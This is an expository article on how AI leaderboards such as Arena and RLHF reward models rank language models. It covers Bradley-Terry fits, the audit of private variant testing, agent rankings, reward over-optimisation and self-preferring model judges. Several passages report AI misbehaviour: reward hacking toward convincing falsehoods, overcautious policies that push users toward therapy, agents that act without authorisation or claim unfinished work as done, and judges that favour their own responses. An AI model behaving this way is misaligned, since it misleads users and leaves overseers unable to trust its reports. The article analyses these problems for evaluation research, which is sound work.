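Since September 2025, another filter has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues described an early version of the idea in 2024. It compares a new voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs and flags the voter if the accumulated evidence becomes too unusual to put down to chance. Such a filter offers some protection against careless voters and people who try to push a model up or down. But because it is based only on how unusual the votes are,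 it may also remove sincere voters with uncommon taste, which would make preferences seem more uniform than they are.

A handful of well-chosen votes can change the leader, but Arena's filters, which discard a tenth of the votes, do not select them for their effect on a particular model. When Arena began applying the filters more consistently to all votes in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed, although the scores of models with few votes could move more.

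### What the fit corrects for

The remaining votes are spread very unevenly across pairs. In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved scheme that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of that kind appear. This correction makes the scores less precise. Suppose one pair has 10,000 votes and another has 100. If both pairs count equally, the average of their two win rates is only about as precise as a simple average of 396 votes, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small pair. Arena acknowledged at the time that the new weights widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the ranking.

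Arena now computes its confidence intervals with the sandwich formula. Chiang and colleagues had chosen it over the bootstrap in their 2024 paper, but the public leaderboard kept using the bootstrap until July 2025. Before switching, Arena compared the two methods and found that they gave nearly the same intervals. The sandwich formula needs far less computation. When LMArena published its ranking code as Arena-Rank, it reported that this change and other improvements had made the code more than 30 times faster.

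Style control uses several regression terms like the one for length in the earlier example:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \sum_k b_k z_k\Big).$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two responses in one feature, such as length or the amount of formatting. The analyst estimates the coefficients $b_k$ and the scores from the same votes. The gap $\theta_i - \theta_j$ predicts the result when both responses have the same style.

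The formula treats style as separate from quality, but a response may be longer because it answers more of the question. Part of the credit for completeness then goes to the length coefficient, and the model's score is too low. A single set of coefficients may also not suit every task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search results differently, and it returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while it studied the problem.

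Arena added two more terms of the same kind to account for biases in the votes from converted chats. Visitors in these battles favoured the response on the left, the sort of home advantage that Hunter's regression constant measures. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena gave each effect its own coefficient in the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

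All these terms remove influences on the votes that Arena regards as irrelevant. The factuality adjustment, which Arena (2026) launched in July, instead adds information about the accuracy of responses that voters may have missed. It ranks models by both accuracy and people's preferences, so the adjusted score no longer predicts how often a model will win a vote.

### Reading the latest table

On 18 November 2026, a Google model led Arena's text leaderboard with 1526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and another Google model was second with 1522 ± 5 points from 20,779 votes. A four-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.6%. If the two errors are roughly independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the votes do not establish which model is better. By 22 November, Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1520, in a table covering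 9.2 million votes and 427 models. A seven-point lead implies an expected win rate of 51.0% and would still fall within an 11-point margin.

Other highly ranked models have scores that are just as close. On 18 November, 20 points separated the fourth model from the twentieth, which gives the fourth an expected win rate of 52.9% against the twentieth.

Arena shows this uncertainty as a rank spread next to each model's position, running from the model's best possible rank to its worst. Arena defines the best rank by the same formula as Chiang and colleagues' approximate rank, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's own. The leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other interval lies entirely above it, and only those of the second and third models extend above 1516, so its spread is 1 to 3.

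A model's rank spread depends partly on how many votes it has. A Moonshot model in 24th place had 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50. A Google model in 21st place had 132,181 votes and a spread of 13 to 31. The Google model's spread still covers 19 positions because so many models have nearly the same score.

Arena suggests treating two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule finds too many ties. On 18 November, the fourth model had a spread of 3 to 10, which overlapped the leader's at rank 3. But the top of its score interval was 1513, below the bottom of the leader's. Either model might be third, but the fourth model is very unlikely to be better than the leader. The scores and their errors are a better basis for comparing two models.

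Arena's scores and ranks depend partly on two optional settings. Leaving out ties spreads the scores out, because ties count as half-wins and pull every pair towards an even result. In a table without ties, the top two models have 1550 and 1547 points. In a table without style control, Xiaomi's best model ranks 11th, compared with 31st in the style-controlled table of 18 November. These two tables seem to come from different days, so new models and votes may explain part of the difference.

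### How good the votes are

The site's founders tested its votes by asking experts to judge some of the same battles. In the 2024 paper, the crowd and the experts agreed on 72% to 83% of them, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Experts also disagree with one another about open-ended responses, so perfect agreement would be an unrealistic standard.

The disagreements between the crowd and experts matter more when they consistently favour one kind of response. Suppose experts prefer A to B in 80% of battles, and each crowd vote matches the experts' choice 75% of the time, whichever model they chose. A then wins 65% of the crowd's votes ($0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25$). Its lead falls from 241 Elo points to 108, but A still ranks first, and more votes make that order more certain. If the crowd's mistakes instead favour, say, responses that sound confident, a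 model can rise by producing more of them, and additional votes would make the wrong order look more certain.

Arena's own corrections show that some errors are systematic. Voters in converted chats favoured the left side and the familiar company, and Arena filters anomalous voters because some people chose arbitrarily. Replacing people with model judges would introduce other biases. In September 2026, Arena reported that language model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did.

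The votes also reflect the interests of a particular group of users. On 22 November, Arena (2026) counted 3.1 million votes in its category for software and IT services, about a third of the total. In that category, the top two models were one point apart instead of seven. Only 5.5% of all prompts qualified as expert-level when Arena introduced a leaderboard for them in November 2025.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to laboratories, runs a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. It also uses people's pairwise choices, but it puts more emphasis on who is choosing and can rank the models separately for different groups of users. Separate rankings address Thurstone's worry about divided groups more directly than a pooled score can, but each is based on fewer votes.

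### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed audit of Arena that combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of these records were public. The team also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their identity, and studied 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models.

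Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the audit after noticing that one of their models appeared in unusually few battles. Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, according to its FAQ. It began as an academic project and is now a company that raised $150 million in its Series A, according to Arena, and another $200 million in October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

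#### Testing many variants and publishing one

The most serious charge concerned unreleased models, which Arena let some companies test under codenames. A company could test several versions and publish only the score of the one it chose to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. They found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some providers knew they could test privately.

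Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if every individual estimate is unbiased. Suppose the variants' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $a$, and measurement error has standard deviation $e$. If $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, the best observed score exceeds the variants' mean by

$$m_N\sqrt{a^2+e^2} = \underbrace{\frac{m_N\,a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+e^2}}}_{\text{better variant}} + \underbrace{\frac{m_N\,e^2}{\sqrt{a^2+e^2}}}_{\text{luck}}.$$

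For ten variants, $m_N$ is 1.54. With $a = 20$ and $e = 10$ Elo points, the published score is about 34 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, and the other seven are due to luck.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, reporting about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Under the formula above, the first figure requires a total spread of 65 points and the second a spread of 27. The gain grows with the number of variants, but it also depends on how much they differ, so neither figure is a general estimate.

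The researchers also tried the practice on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of about ±20, so chance alone could easily produce the 17-point gap, and a company that published only the higher score would have benefited from it. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in voters' preferences.

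Arena defends private testing by saying that developers already compare many versions before a release, and that the site lets the public take part. Its FAQ confirms that providers test different numbers of variants, and that a score joins the leaderboard only if the company decides to release the model and the model meets Arena's requirements. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. They had also asked it to publish every score permanently, which its stated rule does not require.

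Since September 2025, Arena has labeled a model tested anonymously before its release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If they outnumber the earlier votes by three to one and both kinds stay in the fit, the seven points in the example shrink to less than two. The other 27 points remain because the model's developer has chosen the variant that suits Arena's voters best. More votes on the same site cannot show whether that variant is also better for other users.

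#### Uneven sampling

Some models appeared in far more battles than others. In the battles that Singh and colleagues collected in early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The maximum was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Over the audit's longer period, OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. Another 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

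A new model needs many votes quickly, so some uneven sampling is sensible. The adaptive rule in the 2024 paper would also favour uncertain pairs, but regardless of who made the models. Singh and colleagues argued that Arena was following neither that rule nor its December 2024 policy, in which it had promised consistent sampling rates. They recommended returning to the adaptive rule.

The weights Arena introduced in July 2025 address part of this problem by stopping frequently shown pairs from dominating the scores. But a model with little exposure still has few votes and therefore a wide interval. In the table of 18 November 2026, one model from the non-profit institute Ai2 had 819 votes and an interval of ±21 points, while an Anthropic model had 194,909 votes and an interval of ±3. A model's age also affects its vote total, so these figures do not show whether sampling is fairer now. The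 weights also do not affect the other benefit of exposure, the chance to collect users' prompts.

#### Silent removals

Arena regularly stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but that 205 of the 243 models they studied had almost stopped appearing in battles. The policy allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. The researchers pointed out that this wording made it hard to tell which test applied. By their count, Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

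Removing a model can distort its score because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 would not benefit from the later increase. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect with four models and two tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most of the first 1,000 battles used the first task, and most of the next 1,000 used the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final ranking.

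The researchers chose the win rates in this simulation, so it shows that removals can cause a reversal, but not how often they do. Arena met a real case in 2023. When it adopted the batch fit, it began rating two versions of GPT-4 separately, and the March version scored 1201 against 1152 for the June version. Arena recognised that the gap might not reflect a difference in quality, because the March version had left the site before later models arrived and perhaps before the mix of users changed. It brought the old version back and paired it directly with the new one. After 1,000 new votes, the old version was still doing well. This is a good remedy, but Arena can use it only while the provider still offers the old model.

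Singh and colleagues also warned that removing enough models could split the rest into groups with no comparisons between them, which would violate Ford's condition. But Arena explained in August 2025 that battles against models no longer on the leaderboard still contribute to the fit, so two models from different years can remain linked through a chain of retired opponents. Because that link may consist of old votes on old prompts, a change in the prompts is a more likely problem than a complete split. Arena's changelog now refers readers to a public record of retired models, one of the changes the researchers had asked for.

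#### Training on Arena's data

A company that answers Arena's prompts through its own servers can see every prompt sent to its models. Under the policy that Singh and colleagues describe, a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Entering more model variants also brings in more prompts, and the share the researchers collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when they went from one variant to three.

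These prompts help predict later ones. On average, 20% of the prompts that Cohere received were duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Three months after the audit period ended, Arena introduced a stricter rule on repeated prompts, which limits how much such repetition can affect the scores.

To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. A model judge compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The researchers also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to see whether any gain carried over to other tasks.

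| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement on Arena prompts is large, equivalent to about 204 Elo points against this one opponent. Singh and colleagues interpreted it as overfitting because the exam scores did not improve, but that conclusion goes further than the evidence. Arena's data contains open-ended requests from real users, and training on it could make a model better at such requests wherever they come from. A multiple-choice exam would not detect this improvement. A better test would use open-ended prompts from people who had never visited Arena, and have people instead of a model judge the responses.

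The experiment does show that access to the data can greatly improve a model's standing on the leaderboard, whatever the cause. Arena gave its own example in October 2026, when it described training image generators on 5 million of its votes together with explicit quality criteria. This moved one of them up to second place on its text-to-image leaderboard.

### Agents without pairwise votes

In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard for agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, searching the web and writing files. The leaderboard uses no pairwise votes. To compare two agents fairly, a user would have to supervise both through the same job, and these jobs can be long. Arena reports that sessions in one week averaged about 16.5 tool calls.

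Another reason Arena gives for the change is that a vote for a whole agent does not show which part deserved it. An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including its tools and instructions. A Bradley-Terry fit could give each part its own score if the site varied the parts independently. Arena instead chooses the parts at random for each session and measures how the session goes, as in a randomized medical trial. So far, it ranks only the main model, which decides what the agent does next.

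Let $Y_t$ be the outcome of session $t$, and let $\mu_m$ be the average outcome when model $m$ is in charge. With only the main model varying and every model given equal weight in the baseline, the treatment effect and the estimate of each average amount to

$$\tau_m = \mu_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'=1}^{M}\mu_{m'}, \qquad \hat\mu_m = \frac{\sum_{t:\,A_t=m} w_t\,Y_t}{\sum_{t:\,A_t=m} w_t}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of models and $A_t$ is the model chosen for session $t$. The weights $w_t$ correct for unequal chances of selection and give recent sessions more influence. Because models are assigned at random, each gets the same mix of easy and hard tasks on average. If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Like Elo ratings, these scores are relative to the pool.

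Cycles cannot arise, because each model has its own average and is not compared head-to-head with another. But the method loses an advantage of pairwise comparison, where both responses answer the same prompt and so face the same difficulty. Agents working for different users have different tasks, which adds noise. Arena compensates by using many sessions, about 128,000 in that week.

The first version of the ranking averaged five signals:

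- whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the result
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
- whether the agent successfully carried out corrections
- how quickly it recovered after a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

An early table from Arena ranged from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. The choice of equal weights may not suit a user who cares much more about a finished job than about an occasional call to a missing tool.

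Two of the signals undermined the random assignment because each model influenced which of its sessions were compared. The score for corrections counted only turns in which the user had corrected the model, and the score for failed commands counted only sessions with a failure. Suppose one model makes mistakes in 10% of its turns and fixes 60% of them when corrected, while another makes mistakes in 40% and fixes 80%. The second gets the better score for corrections, but it leaves mistakes in 8% of its turns, compared with 4% for the first.

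Arena identified the same fault and changed both signals in the autumn of 2026. Since 30 September, the score for corrections has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so getting something right the first time counts. Since 12 October, the score for commands has measured failures per call, with a language model deciding whether the agent was to blame. Many models changed position on the command score. The fix makes better use of the random assignment, but it makes the ranking depend partly on a model judge.

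On 18 November, Arena announced another methodology update, with new signal definitions and a combined Agent Arena Index. Four days later, it listed separate agent rankings for alignment, work, coding, chat, task outcome, steering and tool use alongside the overall one. The alignment ranking dates from October, when Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and looked for unauthorised actions, false attribution and agents claiming to have finished work they had not done. Users might approve a result without noticing such failures, so a vote between two finished products could easily fail to reflect them.

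## Experiments that link leaderboard votes and reward models

About a year before Arena's first leaderboard, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used the same kind of vote to train reward models and to rate the policies tuned with them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For a separate collection on harmlessness, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers trained the reward models on these choices. When the two responses came from different policies, each choice also counted as a win for one of them, and a batch fit converted the wins into Elo points.

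Elo ratings and rewards both come from the Bradley-Terry formula, so a difference of one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or an expected win rate of 73%. Bai and colleagues called win rates, Elo points and rewards conceptually interchangeable. They could check this by comparing a policy's rating as predicted by a reward model with its rating calculated from crowdworkers' choices.

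### Predicted and measured ratings

On comparisons kept out of training, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a response a 73% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 73% of the time. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

Crowdworkers then compared copies of a policy saved at different stages of tuning. The policy improved a great deal, but the reward model significantly overestimated its ratings. The reward model's good calibration on recorded comparisons did not carry over to a policy tuned to score highly.

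Much of the discrepancy came from differences between the conversations used in tuning and in rating. During tuning, the policy added a single response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the rating test the two competing policies wrote the conversation themselves, turn by turn. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the conversations from the rating test, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings.

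They also suspected that reward gaps do not add up as the formula requires. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, A should beat B 88% of the time, and B should beat C equally often. The formula then gives A a 98% chance against C, but the true figure may well be lower. To test whether the size of the gaps was the cause, they replaced the rewards with counts of which policy the reward model preferred at each turn and fitted Elo ratings to those counts, but this made little difference.

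That last test has its own bias. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reward model scores A's response 1 higher than B's on 80% of turns and 1 lower on the rest. People would choose A 64% of the time, which gives A a 99-point lead. The mean reward difference implies a 104-point lead. But counting the higher-scored response as the winner gives A 80% of the wins and a 241-point lead, because it ignores the disagreement among voters that keeps real ratings closer together. A gap between these results and people's choices therefore does not by itself show that the reward model has learned the wrong preferences.

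The training and test votes also came from the same people. Bai and colleagues included the comparisons between policies in the reward models' training data. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of all the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of choices. Even a perfect match between reward and rating would have shown only that the reward model predicted this small group's choices well.

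### Reward over-optimisation

Tuning searches for responses with high rewards, so it finds responses that the reward model overrates as well as real improvements. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls.

An invented example shows how reward and true value can diverge. A prompt has three possible responses: a plain one with a true value of 0, a good one with a value of 1, and a convincing falsehood with a value of −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the falsehood a reward of 4. The original model produces the three responses 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the time, respectively. The table shows the best policy for two strengths of the penalty $\beta$, using the formula from the derivation of DPO.

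| Policy | Share of falsehoods | Mean reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 3.5% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 50.6% | 2.40 | −0.64 |

Mild tuning improves the policy because good responses are much more common than falsehoods at the start. Stronger tuning ruins it, even though the mean reward rises further. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the falsehood hardly ever appears in them.

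Bai and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They tuned policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. Their scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores, so some of the later gain was specific to its half of the data. This test cannot detect errors that both reward models share. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, and that preference could raise both scores.

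A clearer case came from an earlier stage of the same project. Many of the tuned policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling a slightly unhappy user to seek therapy. They scored extremely well on harmlessness but were much less useful. The researchers blamed their data collection. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response, so the reward model had learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Tuning on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

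Later in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model, instead of people, supplied the labels for training smaller ones. As the researchers optimised against a smaller reward model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

#### How much of a gain is real

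Bai and colleagues found that for much of the tuning, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. They explained that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of that change, and the divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

The constant of proportionality is easy to find in a simple case. Suppose the rewards of the original model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. With penalty $\beta$, the best policy has

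$$\text{reward gain} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad D = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{reward gain} = s\sqrt{2D},$$

where $D$ is the divergence. Now let the reward be the sum of a true value with standard deviation $a$ and an independent error with standard deviation $e$, both following bell curves. The share of the gain that is real is then

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+e^2}.$$

The same fraction appeared when a company published the best of several private Arena scores, which also selects on a noisy measure. If the errors vary as much as the true values, half the gain is false. Under these assumptions, the true value still rises with more tuning. It falls only if the highest rewards tend to go to bad responses, as in the example with the falsehood.

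#### Collecting new votes during tuning

One remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons. Bai and colleagues deployed their latest policies, collected comparisons of the policies' responses, and retrained the reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. Their final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the earliest models' responses but only 67% of comparisons between the tuned policies' responses, probably because the tuned policies gave far fewer bad responses.

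To test the remedy, they tuned one policy on about 44,000 of the earliest comparisons and another on an equal number drawn evenly from the earliest, intermediate and latest data, with all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is stronger evidence than a rise in reward, because people judged the result.

### Choosing a reward model in advance

A developer wants to know whether a reward model is good before spending money on tuning. LMArena raised this question when it introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations in October 2024, noting that a training run guided by a reward model or a model judge can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The most direct test is to tune the same policy with several reward models and have people rate the results, but this requires paying for a training run with each reward model. A cheaper alternative is to measure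 how often each reward model agrees with recorded human choices.

Accuracy on recorded choices doesn't measure what kinds of mistakes a reward model makes. Two reward models can both be right 75% of the time, even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other always prefers a confident tone. A policy trained with the second can easily raise its reward by sounding confident, without improving.

In Anthropic's experiments, the reward model chose the better response in 86% of a set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was confidently wrong on three comparisons, and in each it preferred a response that sounded thorough but contained misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a detailed but inaccurate account of American presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". This was an unusually hard test because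 Anthropic's researchers had written the bad response themselves, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models.

Small differences in reward-model accuracy can also accompany large differences in the tuned policy. The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results predicts that a reward model with 52 billion parameters is only about six percentage points more accurate than one with 13 million, if the formula's logarithms are natural. Yet policies tuned against small reward models eventually performed poorly, and policies of the same sizes did better when tuned against the largest one. Another 52-billion-parameter reward model judged these policies and may have favoured those tuned against a similar model, so human ratings would have been more convincing.

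### A leaderboard for each prompt

Arena's votes can train a network that sits between a leaderboard and a reward model. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to read a prompt $x$ and return a Bradley-Terry score for every generative model on the leaderboard:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta_i(x) - \theta_j(x)\big).$$

Training uses ordinary votes. Each vote compares only two models on one prompt, which is not enough to rate 100 models on that prompt. The network can rate them all only because it learns from similar prompts, just as a reward model learns from similar responses. If it ignored the prompt, it would return the same scores every time and could at best reproduce the ordinary leaderboard.

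The network takes the prompt as input but not the responses, so it can predict which model will do best before any of them has answered. It cannot rate a model that has no votes, because its output has no entry for that model. A reward model can score a new model's responses without any votes for that model, but the responses must be generated first.

Predicting which model will give the preferred answer makes it possible to build a router, a program that sends each prompt to that model. Suppose A leads B by 300 Elo points on coding and trails by 300 on writing, and each task makes up half of the prompts. A and B would tie on a leaderboard that combines both tasks. A router that chose correctly would use A for coding and B for writing, so it would match A on coding and beat it 85% of the time on writing. Without any change to either model, the router's overall win rate against A would be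 67%, equivalent to a lead of 127 points.

The router built for *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. Visitors cast new votes on its answers, so it could not have got there by memorising old ones. But its training votes came from the same site, so the result shows only that the router suits the people and prompts there. An office that handles mostly legal documents might need a different choice of models.

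In February 2026, Arena released Max, a routing product based on more than 5 million votes. A new version in October also handles agent tasks. Arena reports that on these tasks it matches frontier performance at 37% lower cost than the top models.

### AutoEval: a reward model in place of voters

In July 2026, Arena began publishing provisional scores for models before people vote on them. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. To rate a new generative model, Arena takes prompts and responses from recent battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both responses to each prompt and turns the difference between the scores into a probability. These probabilities enter the usual Arena fit as votes, alongside real votes on the other models. Producing a ranking takes less than an hour.

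Using probabilities avoids the difference between mean reward and win rate, provided that the reward model is calibrated. In the earlier example, where A led by 1 on 80% of turns, counting the reward model's choices gave 241 Elo points and averaging its rewards gave 104. AutoEval would record 0.73 of a win for A on those turns and 0.27 on the rest, and the fit would give the correct 99 points.

Training a reward model for a live site has to continue because users' expectations change and the differences between good models become subtler. Arena therefore combines its long record of votes with recent ones. It also models ties explicitly.

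#### How Arena tested it

Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released afterwards. The reward model's ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most of its scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. If this is Spearman's correlation and there were 40 models, a value of 0.98 means that models were typically about two places off.

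Arena also tested AutoEval on pairs of models from a group of more than 40. AutoEval chose the better model over 90% of the time when the live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. When the scores differed by less than 5 points, even the live votes were not enough to distinguish the models.

The split by date makes this a good test of prediction, because the reward model was not trained on votes about the models it rated. It does not test whether the votes are a good measure of quality. Voters on the same site supplied both the training data and the test data, so if they prefer confident mistakes, AutoEval can match them perfectly by giving those mistakes high scores.

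The test also covered models that developers had not tuned against AutoEval. Arena suggests using the system to pick promising candidates from a large pool before a full evaluation. A company that did this many times would favour candidates whose faults the reward model overlooks, much as tuning a policy against the reward model does. Live votes would correct any mistake that ordinary visitors notice, which is a reason to keep the provisional label until enough people have voted.

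*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs with expert judgements for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. Arena compared its image reward model, trained on more than 3 million pairs, only with other pointwise reward models, which score one image at a time. It reports that its model beats the next best by more than 9 points on this benchmark. Because the labels came from experts rather than Arena's visitors, the result suggests that the votes contain information about image quality that holds beyond the site.

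### Tuning image generators on Arena's votes

In October 2026, Arena tuned image generators using a reward that combined what it had learned from 5 million votes with rubrics, which are explicit criteria such as whether the picture contains everything the prompt asked for. FLUX.2-dev rose to second place. According to Arena, the method also moved Ideogram 4 ahead of every open-source model publicly listed on the leaderboard.

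The live-vote result is evidence against harmful over-optimisation, at least of the kind Arena's voters can see. If tuning had merely exploited faults in the reward, the tuned generators should have done badly in those votes. Rubrics may have helped, since a picture that scores well on the vote-based reward because it looks glossy still loses marks if it leaves out an object.

The training data and the test were nevertheless very similar. On 3 June, Arena (2026) listed 5.37 million votes on 66 image models, so the training set was nearly as large as the entire record then. The generators were tuned to the preferences of one group of voters and then ranked by the votes of the same group, against models that may not have had the same data. Singh and colleagues' experiment with a Cohere language model had already shown how much access to Arena's data can help on Arena's prompts. Rank also doesn't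 show how far apart two models are. In the June table, the second-placed model was 104 points behind the first and would have won only about 35% of their comparisons.

Independent voters would provide a stronger test, but it is hard to get precise enough ratings from a small pool of them. *RSI Arena* (2026), for instance, rates models with Arena's style-controlled fit but uses its own votes, with 795 in its first stage and 1,096 in its second. Even if all 795 votes had compared the same two equally good models, the estimated gap between them would have a standard error of about 12 Elo points. Spread over more models, the votes could confirm only a large improvement.

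### Model judges that prefer their own responses

Many developers use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead of training a reward model on votes. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena found that on hard prompts, where neither response is better in every respect, the model judges had trouble making the final decision.

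Model judges may also be contestants. Arena found that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, which could have a large effect on ratings. If people choose a model's responses half the time and the model chooses them 85% of the time, its own votes would put it 301 Elo points ahead of an opponent that people consider its equal. If people choose its responses 30% of the time, the model would choose them 51% of the time, a shift of 154 points. The increase cannot be 70% for every model, because a model that people prefer more than 59% of the time would have to choose itself in more than 100% of comparisons.

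The judge's choices need to be compared with people's because a judge that prefers its own response is not always wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) notes that earlier studies usually found stronger self-preference in larger and more capable models, whose responses may be better. A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer to a hard question because it does not know the right one. To separate this error from favouritism, researchers can replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and see whether the judge still chooses the wrong answer.

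The size of the bias seems to depend on the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had language models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but a judge that adds the same number of points to every story doesn't change the ranking, because the extra points cancel when two stories are compared.

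Self-preference is more damaging when a model judge supplies preference data for tuning. A policy tuned on that data learns to write more like the judge, and if the same judge then rates the policy, the rating rises whether or not people like the result. Using a different judge for the final test helps if the two judges do not share the same preferences.

### How the choice of opponent changes a ranking

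Even an impartial judge can produce a poor ranking if the evaluator chooses the wrong comparisons. Comparing every pair among 22 models takes 231 matches for each prompt, so popular automatic benchmarks compare every model with a single opponent, called the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They ran all 231 matches on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0 with five model judges, or 866,250 comparisons in total. They then used each model in turn as the anchor and checked how well the resulting ranking agreed with the one from all the comparisons.

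With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking and reversed five of the 231 pairs. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the group, with a correlation of 0.818, or 21 reversed pairs. Weak anchors also did badly. The same pattern appeared with the other judges and on a second set of prompts. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

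The Bradley-Terry model cannot correct for a bad choice of anchor. When every comparison involves the anchor, the other models are linked only through it, so the fit exactly reproduces each model's log-odds against the anchor. Ranking by fitted score then gives the same order as ranking by win rate against the anchor.

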